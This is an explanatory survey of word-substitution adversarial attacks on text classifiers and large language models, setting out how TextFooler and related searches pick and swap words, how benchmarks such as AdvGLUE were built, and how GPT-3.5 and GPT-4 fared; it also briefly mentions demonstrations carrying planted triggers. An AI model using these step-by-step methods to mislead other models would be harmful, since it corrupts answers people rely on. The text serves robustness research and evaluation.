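# Word-substitution attacks on the prompts and inputs of large language models

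## How word-substitution attacks work, and what a language model gives them to attack

A word-substitution attack is a search for a few word replacements that keep a text's meaning but change a model's answer. A typical target is a program that labels film reviews as positive or negative. An attacker takes a review that the program labels correctly and swaps two or three words for near-synonyms. The program then gives the opposite label, although a human reader would still give the original one. Researchers built the best-known algorithms between 2018 and 2020 to attack text classifiers (models that sort a text into one of a few fixed categories). From 2023, they applied the same algorithms to large language models that follow written instructions. These attacks aim to cause a wrong answer on an ordinary task, such as judging a review or translating a sentence, rather than to extract output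 that a model's makers have forbidden.

The idea comes from image recognition, where an attacker can shift every pixel by an amount too small to see. Text can't be changed that finely, and even a tiny edit can change the right answer. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a gender classifier whose label changes correctly when "she" becomes "he" in its input. Attacks on single characters mostly produce typos, which a spell checker can undo, and attacks that paraphrase whole sentences tend to lose the meaning. Synonym swaps partly avoid both problems, and *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) still describes them as the most widely adopted approach.

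Bouri and Saoud also state the problem compactly. Let S(w) be the set of synonyms of a word w. The altered versions of a text are all the texts made by keeping each word w or replacing it with a member of S(w). A classifier is robust on that text if it labels them all correctly. The attacker needs only one version that the classifier gets wrong, but a twenty-word review with four synonyms for each word has 5²⁰ versions, about 95 trillion, so the attack's success depends on which few hundred the attacker tries.

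### The search, step by step

The model under attack is called the victim model. The attacker usually cannot see inside it and can only submit a text and read the predicted label and the model's confidence in that label. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a simple version of the search, and the settings below are those of TextFooler.

1. Score the words. The algorithm deletes one word at a time and records how far the confidence in the correct label falls. That fall is the word's importance score, $I(w_i) = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i})$, where $F_Y$ is the confidence in the correct label Y, X is the text and $X_{\setminus w_i}$ is the text without the word. If the deletion alone flips the label, the score also includes the rise in confidence in the new label. The algorithm sorts the words by score and drops stop words such as "the" and "when",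 because replacing those wrecks the grammar.
2. List candidates for the top word. TextFooler takes up to 50 nearest neighbours from a set of word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words of similar meaning close together. A candidate needs a cosine similarity above 0.7 to the original word.
3. Reject the unsuitable ones. A candidate must have the same part of speech as the original. The whole sentence, with the candidate in place, must also stay above a similarity threshold according to a separate sentence-encoding model.
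4. Substitute and query. If any surviving candidate flips the label, TextFooler picks the one whose sentence is closest to the original and stops. If none does, it keeps the candidate that lowers the confidence most and moves to the next word on the list. When the list runs out, the attack has failed.

One of the models attacked was BERT, a language model that researchers of that period fine-tuned into classifiers for particular tasks. On IMDB film reviews averaging 215 words, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing 6.1% of the words. It needed an average of 1,134 queries per review, compared with 166 for one-sentence reviews of about 20 words.

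The ranking in step 1 seems mainly to reduce the number of words an attack has to change. When Jin and colleagues chose words at random instead and held the share of changed words fixed, the attack was far weaker. BERT's accuracy on the short film reviews was 68.3% after the random attack and 11.5% after the ranked one. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) tested a version that ignores importance and goes through the review from the first word to the last. It reduced a convolutional network's accuracy on IMDB to 10.0%, against 5.5% for their ranked attack, but it changed 15.1% of the words, while the ranked attack changed 3.8%. An attacker who may change as many words as necessary can therefore do without a good ranking, but the resulting text is further from the original.

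### One review, with invented numbers

Take the review "A slow but moving film with a superb cast." All the figures in this example are invented. The victim model labels the review positive with confidence 0.92. Masking each word in turn gives this:

| Word masked | Confidence in "positive" | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| moving | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| but | 0.86 | 0.06 |
| cast | 0.90 | 0.02 |
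| film | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| a, with, a (each) | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| slow | 0.95 | −0.03 |

"Slow" has a negative score because removing it raises the model's confidence. The algorithm starts with "superb". Its neighbour "superbly" fails the part-of-speech check. Of the two candidates that remain, "terrific" leaves the confidence at 0.88 and "first-rate" lowers it to 0.57. Neither flips the label, so the algorithm keeps "first-rate" and goes on to "moving". "Travelling" fails the sentence comparison, "touching" lowers the confidence to 0.52, and "affecting" lowers it to 0.41. With only two labels, 0.41 for positive means 0.59 for negative, so the label flips and the search stops.

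The altered review is "A slow but affecting film with a first-rate cast." No reader would call it negative. The search used 14 queries: one for the original, nine for the masked versions and four for the candidates. It changed two of the nine words, a word modification rate of 22%. That is just within the 25% limit that Zang and colleagues set in their experiments. Short texts reach such limits after only a few changes.

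### Where the algorithms differ

TextFooler's main relatives differ from it in where the candidates come from and in how the search moves through them.

Ren and colleagues' PWWS algorithm takes synonyms from WordNet, a hand-built lexical database, and swaps names of people or places for other names of the same type. For each word, it first finds the replacement that lowers the model's confidence most. It then ranks the words by that drop multiplied by a weight for the original word's importance. The weights come from a softmax, a function that turns the importance scores into positive shares summing to one. When the scores are small, the weights are nearly equal. In the invented review, "superb" would get only about 9% more weight than "moving", so the ranking would depend mostly on the drop in confidence.

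*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) computes importance scores by masking words, then feeds the unmasked sentence to BERT and takes its most probable words at each position as candidates. The words stay visible in this second step because if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. One pass through BERT supplies candidates for ordinary words at every position, and these suit the context, which synonyms from a thesaurus may not. BERT does not separate synonyms from antonyms, so sentiment tasks need an extra filter to remove opposites. On IMDB, the attack reduced the BERT classifier's accuracy to 11.4% by changing 4.4% of the words, and it used 454 queries per review, fewer than half as many as TextFooler.

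SememePSO, from Zang and colleagues, finds substitutes using HowNet, a database that describes each sense of a word by its sememes, or basic units of meaning. Two words of the same part of speech can replace each other if a sense of one has the same sememes as a sense of the other. The algorithm does not rank words by importance. It keeps a swarm of 60 altered texts and runs for at most 20 rounds. In each round, it moves every text towards that text's own best version so far and the best version in the whole swarm, and it also makes some random swaps.

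Both the HowNet candidates and the swarm search contributed to the result. Against BERT on SST-2, a collection of short film-review sentences, a one-word-at-a-time search succeeded on 64.6% of the texts with WordNet synonyms and 74.8% with HowNet candidates. The swarm search over the HowNet candidates reached 91.2%. HowNet has about 11 substitutes per word on SST-2, compared with about three in WordNet, but some of them are only loosely synonyms. For "pie", which has no synonyms in WordNet, the HowNet list includes "cheese", "popcorn" and "ham". Replacing "pie" with "popcorn" leaves a review as positive or negative as it was before but changes its meaning.

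These algorithms are easy to reuse because they are built from separate parts. TextAttack, a software library, assembles PWWS from a goal (any wrong label), constraints (no changes to stop words, and no word changed twice), a transformation (the WordNet swap) and a search method. An experimenter can test the goal against a new victim model without changing the other parts.

### Does the altered text still mean the same?

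All of this assumes that a person would still give the original label to an altered text that passes the automatic checks. An altered text is a valid example if a person would do so. If the example isn't valid, a change in the model's label doesn't show that the model made a mistake, because the new label may be correct for the new text.

In one example that Ren and colleagues print, a review begins "Ah man this movie was funny as hell". The algorithm changes "funny" to "laughable", and the label goes from positive to negative. The rest of the review is warm, and most people would probably still call it positive. But "laughable" expresses scorn, unlike "funny", so a model that becomes less confident after the change has not obviously made a mistake.

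Measurements of validity from the classifier era disagree. Jin and colleagues had judges label a mix of original and altered sentences, with 100 altered ones per task. The labels for the two versions matched 92% of the time on film reviews and 85% on SNLI, a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. A swap that would be harmless in a review can change the correct answer in SNLI. For example, "a kid is running" follows from a sentence about a kid in a red hat, but "a girl is running" does not. Zang and colleagues got lower figures on SST-2. Their annotators gave the correct label to 90.0% of the original sentences and to between 65.5% and 74.5% of the altered ones, depending on the attack and the victim. The two studies used different texts, attacks and scoring, so their figures are not exactly comparable. But the second study had unaltered text labelled under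 the same conditions, and compared with that text, every algorithm tested, including SememePSO, lowered validity by 15 to 25 points.

A high success rate can include many altered texts that people no longer label the original way. In the same study, Zang and colleagues loosened the limits on an older attack that picks candidates by embedding distance and a language model's score. Its success rate against BERT on SST-2 rose from 66.2% to 83.5%, but the share of successes that were valid, meaning that people still gave the text its original label, fell from 74.5% to 56.5%. Multiplying the two rates gives about 49 valid flips per 100 texts before the change and 47 after. On this estimate, which relies on human judgements of a sample of 200 altered texts, the whole gain came from invalid flips. Later experimenters therefore often add a fidelity filter, an automatic rule that rejects altered texts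 that differ too much from the original. Such a rule can count changed words or compare embeddings, but it can't establish how a person would label the text.

### What an instruction-tuned model adds

A classifier takes only the text to judge and returns a label with a confidence. An instruction-tuned language model, which is further trained to carry out requests written in plain language, takes a longer input and writes its answer. In *PromptRobust*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) write this input as [P, x]. P is the instruction, for example "Decide whether this film review is positive or negative, and answer with one word." The sample x is the text the instruction applies to, such as the review about the superb cast. Often the prompt also contains a few worked examples E, which are reviews with their correct labels, and the input becomes [P, E, x].

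An attacker can therefore change words in three places: the sample, the worked examples and the instruction. The sample is the familiar target, and the earlier discussion of importance scores and candidates applies to it with little adjustment. In the worked examples, swapping a word in a review or its label word changes what the model has to imitate. In the instruction, "decide" might become "determine", or "review" might become "critique".

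The location decides how far the damage can spread. An altered sample can spoil one answer. People reuse an instruction over many samples, so an altered instruction can spoil the answers to all of them, with every sample left clean. Zhu and colleagues accordingly define the attack on an instruction as a search for the change $\delta$ that maximises the model's total error over a whole dataset D:

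$$\max_{\delta} \sum_{(x,y) \in D} L[f([P+\delta,\, x]),\, y]$$

Here f is the model, y the correct answer to sample x, and L a measure of how wrong the response is. The change must stay within the experimenter's limits. Testing one candidate word now takes a pass over many samples, whereas the attack on a single review needed one query. To be valid, a change to a sample must leave people still giving it the original label, while a change to an instruction must leave them still understanding the same task.

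Written output also complicates the attack. Step 1 of the search requires the model's confidence in the correct label, but a written answer such as "Positive" doesn't include one, so the attacker has to be able to read the model's probabilities for its next words. Someone also has to turn the answer into a label, which is easy for "Positive" but harder for a paragraph that praises the cast and complains about the pace. Translation has no label to flip, so the attack can only lower a quality score.

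An attacker who cannot get confidence scores from the target model can alter the text against a surrogate model that provides them, then try the result on the target. The attack transfers if the altered text also causes errors in the target. AdvGLUE, a benchmark that Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Adversarial GLUE*, provides texts for testing transfer, already altered against BERT and its relative RoBERTa. AdvGLUE and PromptRobust both use TextFooler and BERT-Attack, and AdvGLUE also uses SememePSO. Neither uses PWWS, so scores on them are not direct evidence about that algorithm.

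### Counting a success

The simplest measure is robust accuracy, the share of altered samples that a model answers correctly. Researchers use the name "attack success rate" for two different quantities, one of which is the share of altered samples that the model answers incorrectly.

Suppose a model answers 100 samples. It gets 88 right before the alteration and 78 right afterwards, and all 78 are among the original 88. Robust accuracy is 78%. If every wrong answer counts as a success for the attack, the success rate is 22 out of 100, or 22%. If only the newly wrong answers count, it is 10 out of 88, or 11.4%. The first figure includes 12 samples that the model got wrong with no help from anyone. On that definition an attack that changes nothing would already score 12%. (The performance drop rate that Zhu and colleagues use for altered instructions, 1 minus the altered score divided by the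 clean score, also comes to 11.4% here.)

Li and colleagues describe the success rate as the "counter-part" of accuracy after the attack, so it includes every wrong answer, even those that were wrong before the attack. Wang and colleagues calculate the rate only over samples that the model answered correctly before the attack. Zang and colleagues attack only texts that the victim model had classified correctly, so the two definitions give the same rate.

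Jin and colleagues define the success rate as wrong predictions divided by the total number of altered examples, which sounds like the first definition, but their figures fit the second. For one victim model on SNLI, they report 84.3% accuracy before the attack, 3.5% after it, and a success rate of 95.8%. That rate matches (84.3 − 3.5) / 84.3, whereas counting every wrong answer would give 96.5%. Their definition gives 95.8% only if they altered no examples that the model had already got wrong.

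When a strong classifier faces a very effective attack, the choice of definition changes the attack success rate by less than a percentage point. The choice matters much more when the model is mediocre at the task or the attack is weak. If a language model gets 60 of 100 samples right before the alteration and the same 60 right afterwards, the success rate is 40% under a definition that counts every wrong answer, and zero under one that counts only the answers the attack made wrong.

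## Examples built against BERT, given to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In an early test of word-substitution attacks on chat models, researchers in 2023 gave altered texts from AdvGLUE, a 2021 benchmark, to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. An earlier team had altered the texts to mislead BERT and RoBERTa. Nobody had searched for the words most likely to mislead GPT-4, so the test measured how well the earlier attacks transferred. The results depend heavily on which altered texts AdvGLUE contains, and the team that built it discarded about nine in ten of those it generated.

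### Building the benchmark

GLUE is a collection of English-language tests for text classifiers. Wang and colleagues used five of its tasks:

- SST-2 asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative.
- QQP asks whether two questions posted on the website Quora mean the same.
- MNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.
- RTE asks only whether the sentence follows.
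- QNLI asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

"Adversarial GLUE" took up to 1,000 samples per task from GLUE's development sets and applied 14 attack methods. Five alter words, five alter whole sentences (for instance, by paraphrasing them or adding a random web address), and four supply difficult texts that people wrote directly or generated from templates.

TextFooler, BERT-Attack and SememePSO are three of the word-level methods. TextBugger also begins by finding the important words, but it then misspells them. It splits a word with a space, drops a letter, swaps two letters, or replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key or a lookalike such as "0" for "o". CompAttack combines misspellings with synonyms and needs access to the model's internals.

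The searches ran against three surrogate models fine-tuned on GLUE: BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. The altered texts then had to pass three checks.

1. Transfer. A text produced against one surrogate had to mislead the other two as well.
2. Fidelity. A word-level example could change at most 15% of the words. The invented review about the superb cast, with two of its nine words changed, would have failed here.
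3. Human judgement. Five crowd workers labelled each remaining text. All of them had first labelled 20 practice samples with at least 85% correct. A text stayed in if four of the five agreed and the majority's label was the original one.

### What the checks removed

The table shows each word-level attack's success rate before and after these checks, as a percentage of the samples that the surrogates had answered correctly. The last column shows the filter rate, which is the share of successful examples that the checks removed, as a range across the five tasks.

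| Attack | SST-2 | MNLI | RTE | QNLI | QQP | Filter rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 95.4 → 9.0 | 61.5 → 1.6 | 75.7 → 8.1 | 67.0 → 2.9 | 48.6 → 1.7 | 89–98% |
| BERT-Attack | 39.8 → 4.0 | 65.0 → 2.6 | 72.1 → 5.6 | 60.5 → 2.7 | 43.7 → 0.8 | 90–98% |
| SememePSO | 89.1 → 8.3 | 78.5 → 3.5 | 76.7 → 6.2 | 71.9 → 3.9 | 45.9 → 1.5 | 91–97% |
| TextBugger (typos) | 88.1 → 8.9 | 69.4 → 8.9 | 85.9 → 10.0 | 82.5 → 5.9 | 57.9 → 5.9 | 87–93% |
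| CompAttack | 31.9 → 4.0 | 68.6 → 3.1 | 73.4 → 7.0 | 67.2 → 4.1 | 49.3 → 3.1 | 87–95% |

Wang and colleagues write in their abstract that around 90% of the generated examples change the original meaning or mislead human annotators, but their breakdown of the word-level attacks doesn't support this. On SST-2, 62% of the examples failed to transfer, 16% changed too many words, and people rejected another 12%. On the other four tasks, people rejected between 10% and 14% of all examples. An example that fails to transfer, such as one that misleads BERT but not RoBERTa, is no use for this benchmark, but its meaning may be intact.

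A better measure of invalidity is the share of texts that people rejected among those they saw. That share was a little over half on SST-2 and about 70% on MNLI and QNLI, which is still very high for texts that had already passed the 15% limit. The transfer check, which kept texts that changed the answers of three models, may have raised it. If a swap turns a positive review into a negative one, every competent model should change its answer, so invalid examples are more likely to pass the check.

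People were much more forgiving of misspellings than of word substitutions. On SST-2, they rejected about 22% of the TextBugger examples they saw, compared with 52% for BERT-Attack, 63% for TextFooler and 65% for SememePSO. Readers can recover "bubble" from "bybble", but a poorly chosen synonym doesn't show them which word it replaced.

This tolerance shaped the finished benchmark, in which 933 of the 2,546 word-level test items are TextBugger's typos. Another 1,251 came from TextFooler, BERT-Attack and SememePSO, and the other 362 from CompAttack. Those 1,251 items are only a quarter of all 4,978 test items, so an average score on AdvGLUE is a weak measure of how a model handles synonym swaps. The scores for each attack are more useful.

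The surviving swaps count as valid examples, but they don't always read well. In one QQP item, SememePSO replaced "influenced" with "infected", so the question became which people "have infected your life the most". At least four of five annotators still matched it with a question about influence, presumably because they guessed the intended word. In an SST-2 item, BERT-Attack changed "far less funny" to "far smaller funny".

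Even on AdvGLUE's curated texts, a randomly chosen annotator agreed with the majority only 85% to 92% of the time, depending on the task. Some of the items a model gets wrong may therefore be ones that individual people would also get wrong.

Classifiers from 2021 scored far below that. ELECTRA, which played no part in producing the texts, averaged 93.2% on GLUE and 41.7% on AdvGLUE. It scored 23.0% on AdvGLUE's version of RTE, where guessing would score about 50%. The best model tested, DeBERTa, averaged 60.9% on AdvGLUE. BERT's average of 33.7% is less informative, because the automatic attacks contributed only texts that had already misled a BERT model.

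### What people make of unfiltered attacks

AdvGLUE's annotators saw only texts that had survived two automatic filters. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) studied the output of nine word-level attacks in their default settings, without a transfer check. The attacks targeted versions of DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, trained to judge reviews of films and businesses. The study included only texts of up to 50 words. In the part that measured validity, each of the 378 participants labelled five altered texts mixed with five originals. The questionnaire stated that a program might have replaced some words but did not indicate how it chose them.

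People gave the original label to 88.78% of the unaltered texts and 71.86% of the altered ones, so the alterations account for a drop of about 17 percentage points. Dyrmishi and colleagues emphasise that people would put 28% of the altered texts in a different class, but people also disagreed with the recorded label on 11% of the unaltered texts.

The figure varied widely by attack. It was 85.9% for TextFooler, and the study found no statistically significant difference from the originals. It was 74.8% for PWWS, 71.1% for BERT-Attack and 63.5% for SememePSO. BAE and CLARE, two other attacks that take their candidates from a masked language model, reached only 55.4%, not much better than chance.

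In the study, the share of changed words showed no correlation with whether people kept the original label, though texts with more changes looked more suspicious and were less clear. The usual limit on changed words, such as AdvGLUE's 15%, may therefore make altered text look more natural while doing little to keep its label the same. An automatic grammar checker was also a poor substitute for human readers. It found errors of any kind in only 17.7% of the altered texts, while people reported newly introduced errors in 40.6%.

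An earlier study reported more favorable results for the same algorithms. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, attacked a RoBERTa classifier on 170 IMDB reviews and asked people to rate the sentiment of the altered reviews from very negative to very positive. Among the texts that changed the classifier's label, 93% of TextFooler's kept their original sentiment, compared with 82% for both SememePSO and BAE. TextFooler scored higher than the other two algorithms in both studies, but the studies' figures for BAE differ by 27 percentage points.

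Differences in method could explain much of that gap. IMDB reviews are usually far longer than 50 words, so a few bad swaps have less effect on the overall verdict. Mozes and colleagues also averaged the ratings of three or four people for each text, while the 2023 study counted each person's label separately. Averaging cancels out some individual mistakes.

Mozes and colleagues also had crowd workers attack the classifier by changing words in the same reviews. The workers were told to preserve meaning and grammar, and they saw the classifier's response after each attempt. They changed the label on 49% of the reviews with about 11 queries on average, far fewer than the algorithms use. Yet only 58% of their successful texts kept the original sentiment. Even people trying to preserve meaning often changed the label by changing the sentiment itself, so the validity problem does not come only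 from crude algorithms with bad synonym lists.

Both studies cover sentiment only, and the risk of an invalid example is probably greater in inference tasks such as MNLI and RTE.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the altered texts

*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested the March 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the AdvGLUE test set. The scores apply to those two models, which OpenAI has since replaced. Four people worked on both AdvGLUE and *DecodingTrust*, including Boxin Wang, the lead author of both papers.

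The models received no worked examples. Each prompt had a system prompt (general directions given before the user's message), a task instruction and the sample. Only the sample contained altered words. For QQP, for example, the instruction was to decide whether two questions had the same meaning and to answer with exactly "yes" or "no".

The experimenters tried three templates. One was plain, and another described the task in more detail. The third added a system prompt warning that an adversary might have introduced typos, grammatical errors or synonyms, which the model should try to ignore. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on the original and altered samples, and the percentage of answers that were not among the allowed labels. It also includes the best model on AdvGLUE's public leaderboard for comparison.

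| Model and template | Original | Altered | Fall in points | Answers outside the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain | 87.61 | 78.18 | 9.43 | 0.25 → 0.24 |
| GPT-4, detailed task | 83.72 | 74.75 | 8.97 | 0.02 → 1.16 |
| GPT-4, warning | 88.32 | 78.41 | 9.91 | 0.14 → 0.34 |
| GPT-3.5, plain | 79.14 | 67.37 | 11.77 | 1.09 → 2.12 |
| GPT-3.5, detailed task | 74.23 | 63.24 | 10.99 | 2.26 → 5.32 |
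| GPT-3.5, warning | 78.49 | 64.06 | 14.43 | 2.62 → 9.82 |
| Best leaderboard model | 92.66 | 65.77 | 26.89 | – |

Each fall in the table is the original score minus the altered score. For GPT-4 with the plain template, the paper gives 8.97 instead of 9.43. The 8.97 is correct for the row below and seems to have been copied by mistake. The paper also gives 10.17 instead of 10.99 for GPT-3.5 with the detailed task description. Neither error affects the comparison between models.

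With the plain template, GPT-4 lost about a third as many points as the leaderboard model, and GPT-3.5 lost fewer than half as many. On altered text, GPT-3.5 was only slightly more accurate than the leaderboard model, because it had scored 13.5 points lower on the original text.

The smaller falls may mean that GPT-4 copes better with unusual wording in general, or that the altered texts, which the attackers had tailored to BERT and RoBERTa, were a poor fit for a different kind of model. A transfer test can't separate these explanations. The second must account for at least part of the result, since GPT-4's accuracy fell much further when the same team produced new texts against open chat models.

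The losses also varied widely by task. With the plain template, GPT-4 fell from 87.40% to 69.92% on SST-2, a loss of 17.5 points. On QQP it went from 91.87% to 92.18%, so the alterations had no measurable effect. GPT-3.5 lost 21.6 points on SST-2 and 3.4 on QQP. In one SST-2 item, replacing "experienced" with "skilled" made GPT-4 give the wrong sentiment.

In a separate experiment in the same paper, Wang, Chen and colleagues replaced words in SST-2 sentences with Shakespearean forms, such as "doth" for "do", without searching for replacements that would cause errors. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 94.38% to 92.66% and GPT-3.5's from 88.65% to 83.26%. These losses of 1.7 and 5.4 points are small compared with those on AdvGLUE's SST-2 items, which helps to show how much of the AdvGLUE loss comes from the attackers' search rather than from odd vocabulary.

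The two experiments also had different baseline accuracies. On the unaltered versions of AdvGLUE's SST-2 items, GPT-4 scored 87.40%, seven points less than on the full development set from which most of those items came. The prompts may account for some of that gap. Selection is another likely cause, because attacks succeed most easily on borderline sentences, which are harder for GPT-4 even when unaltered.

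#### Did a warning help?

Wang, Chen and colleagues conclude that neither the detailed task description nor the warning significantly influenced robustness. GPT-4's averages on altered text fit this conclusion, at 78.18% without the warning and 78.41% with it. Its score on SST-2 rose from 69.92% to 75.07% with the warning, but small losses on QQP and QNLI offset most of the gain.

The warning seems to have hurt GPT-3.5's performance somewhat. Accuracy on altered text was 3.3 points lower with the warning, while answers outside the allowed labels rose from 2.12% to 9.82%. Such answers can't match the correct label, so they could account for the whole loss. GPT-3.5 often responded to altered samples by pointing out that the sentence was jumbled, ungrammatical or unclear. A system prompt about typos and grammatical errors may have encouraged such comments. When GPT-4 answered outside the allowed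 labels, it tended to call a review "neutral", although the only options were positive and negative.

These are failures that a fine-tuned classifier can't produce, and they remained rare for GPT-4, at no more than 1.16% under any template.

#### Reading the success rates by attack

Wang, Chen and colleagues define robust accuracy as 1 minus the attack success rate, so their success rates include samples the model would have got wrong without the attack. The AdvGLUE paper excluded such samples, so TextFooler's 95.4% success rate against the surrogates on SST-2 isn't comparable with its 24.9% against GPT-4.

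The next table gives the DecodingTrust success rates for the word-level attacks, averaged over tasks. It has SemAttack where AdvGLUE has CompAttack. The last row gives the models' error rate on unaltered text with the plain template, which is 100 minus the accuracy in the previous table.

| Attack | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24.9% | 30.3% |
| BERT-Attack | 23.7% | 31.0% |
| SememePSO | 20.9% | 31.7% |
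| SemAttack | 20.2% | 24.8% |
| TextBugger (typos) | 9.4% | 19.5% |
| No attack | 12.4% | 20.9% |

TextBugger's rates are lower than the error rates on unaltered text. The comparison is rough, since each attack uses a different selection of samples, and some selections may be easier than others. Still, it provides no evidence that typos chosen to mislead BERT harmed either GPT model on average. Individual typos could still work. For example, misspelling "unrelated" as "uernlated" changed GPT-4's answer on an inference item from a correct "no" to "yes".

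The synonym swaps in TextFooler, BERT-Attack and SememePSO raised GPT-4's error rate by 8 to 13 points over its rate on unaltered text, and GPT-3.5's by 9 to 11 points. By this estimate, the swaps affected the two models about equally, and the attacks succeeded less often against GPT-4 mainly because it was better at the tasks to begin with.

The AdvGLUE results for older models fit the same pattern. BERT got 32.0% of the items with TextBugger's typos right and 42.0% of those with TextFooler's synonym swaps. The order reversed for DeBERTa, which got 74.9% and 65.1%, and GPT-4 got about 91% and 75%. Both attacks were less effective on the newer models, but synonym swaps lost strength more slowly. Because typos make up over a third of AdvGLUE's word-level items, averages that include them overstate how well newer models handle synonyms.

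Sentence-level attacks transferred to GPT-4 more effectively than word-level attacks such as synonym swaps, averaging 31.6% compared with 19.8%.

### Successive versions of the same models

A chat model can change while its name stays the same, so a score from March 2023 may not hold even for the next release. In *Robustness Over Time*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2023) tested successive versions of OpenAI's models and of the open models Llama and Qwen, and they later extended the study to GPT-4o and Qwen3. They also altered more of the prompt. With no worked examples, they tested all four combinations of clean and altered instruction and sample. When the prompt included three worked examples, these could also be clean or altered, which made eight combinations.

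The altered samples came from AdvGLUE, and the altered instructions came from the collection that Zhu and colleagues published. Not all of the altered instructions contain word substitutions. One for SST-2 keeps the original wording and adds the meaningless string "5yWbBXztUY" at the end. The scores for altered instructions therefore combine the effects of several kinds of alteration.

GPT-3.5 did not improve steadily. These are its SST-2 scores with no worked examples, a clean sample and an altered instruction. The performance drop rate is calculated from the two scores.

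| GPT-3.5 version | Clean | Altered instruction | Performance drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 87.4% | 55.6% | 36% |
| November 2023 | 18.9% | 3.8% | 80% |
| January 2024 | 74.2% | 43.0% | 42% |

Much of what the test measured in the November version, which looks by far the most fragile, was a failure to follow instructions that was there before any attack. This version scored 18.9% on the clean SST-2 inputs, where guessing would get about half right, so it must usually have returned neither of the two labels. Liu and colleagues inspected the outputs and found that it often ignored the required answer format.

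The same caution applies to GPT-4. On MNLI with worked examples, the four versions tested scored 87.1%, 83.7%, 85.9% and 68.5% with clean prompts. With an altered instruction, they scored 87.7%, 82.7%, 85.0% and 65.2%. The newest version, from April 2024, scored lowest in both conditions. Almost all of the gap between it and the other versions was already present with the clean prompt, and the altered instruction lowered its score by only about three points.

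Liu and colleagues conclude that upgrades don't consistently make models more robust. This conclusion holds for accuracy on altered prompts, which is what a user would notice. The results are weaker evidence that newer versions had become more sensitive to changed words, because changes in answer format and in accuracy on unaltered prompts also affected the scores.

Their evidence that Qwen models are particularly vulnerable to altered samples is also weak. Across the three Qwen size groups, altered samples gave lower scores than clean ones in 12 of 20, 9 of 15 and 8 of 15 comparisons, or 29 of 50 in total. That is not far from what chance would produce if the alterations had no effect.

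In weekly tests in early 2024, GPT-3.5's scores fell on SST-2, MNLI and QNLI and rose on QQP in mid-February, for both clean and altered samples. OpenAI had just switched the general name "gpt-3.5-turbo" from the June 2023 version to the January 2024 one. GPT-4's scores changed little over the same period.

To look for a cause, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on about 20,000 samples meant to make it refuse harmful requests. Its scores in the misclassification test fell from 83.8% to 52.2% on SST-2 and from 57.7% to 38.3% on MNLI. Training for one purpose can evidently damage performance on another, but a single small model can't establish that this happened in OpenAI's products. Before this fine-tuning, the model scored 1.9% on RTE and 5.3% on QNLI, both two-way choices, which again suggests that it gave answers in the wrong format.

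### Altering the worked examples

An attacker can target the worked examples in a prompt, which the person supplying the sample may never see. *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) presents advICL, an attack that changes only these examples and aims to make the model misjudge the unaltered sample. It uses the TextAttack library with a mask that protects the sample from changes. As in earlier attacks, the algorithm ranks words by importance and then tries edits on each. There are four kinds of edit: inserting a character, deleting one, swapping characters, and replacing the word with another. The first three produce misspellings, so advICL is only partly a word-substitution attack.

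Validity means something slightly different for worked examples, because an altered example must still illustrate the task correctly. Otherwise, the attacker has just given the model false information. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) fixes the instruction, the label names, the order of the worked examples and the sample, and allows changes only to the input half of each example. The changed example must still be correct for the task, and a stricter version also requires its original answer to stay the same. For instance, the experimenters add an irrelevant number to a mathematical word problem but leave the question, the reasoning steps and the answer unchanged.

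Wang, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 counterfactual demonstrations, which are worked examples where small edits to a text change its correct label. They found that these did not mislead either model and generally helped both. One plausible reason is that a pair of nearly identical texts with different labels shows a model which words matter. But both models did follow demonstrations that contained a planted trigger linked to a wrong answer, especially when those demonstrations were placed close to the test input.

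In experiments with worked examples of both kinds, Liu and colleagues found that the effect of altering each part of the prompt varied by dataset, and that no one part was the weakest on all of them.

### Could the models have seen the test before?

A language model may have been trained on a published test and its answers. AdvGLUE offered some protection against this because Wang and colleagues published only the 738 development items and kept the 4,978 test items hidden. Outsiders had to upload a model to a server to get a score. The DecodingTrust experiment used the hidden items in 2023, so its results are less likely to be affected by this problem than results on the published items would be.

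The protection is incomplete because the attacks started from GLUE's development sets, which were public along with their labels. A model could have memorised the original review and its label without ever seeing the altered version. This could bias the results in either direction. Memorising the original would raise the clean score and make the drop in score look larger, but an altered text that differs by only one or two words might also lead the model to repeat the memorised label, making the drop look smaller. If the altered texts themselves had entered the training data, the model would look more robust than it is, and new substitutions could still mislead it.

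Liu and colleagues thought their test material was unlikely to overlap with the models' training data, but acknowledged that they could not confirm this because OpenAI and Meta, the maker of Llama, had not released that data. They recommended building new test sets for later models.

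## Attacks rerun against open chat models

GPT-4's modest losses on AdvGLUE left open whether the model copes well with odd wording or the texts were better suited to fooling BERT. Wang and colleagues tested this in a further experiment in *DecodingTrust* by running the same searches against models more similar to GPT-4, which produced a new set of texts called AdvGLUE++. GPT-4's average accuracy fell from 78.18% on AdvGLUE to between 55.64% and 63.34% on the new texts, depending on which surrogate model the search had used. Human annotators had checked the altered texts in AdvGLUE, but nobody checked those in AdvGLUE++, so some of the answers marked wrong may be correct for texts whose meaning had changed.

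### Attacking a model that has no label scores

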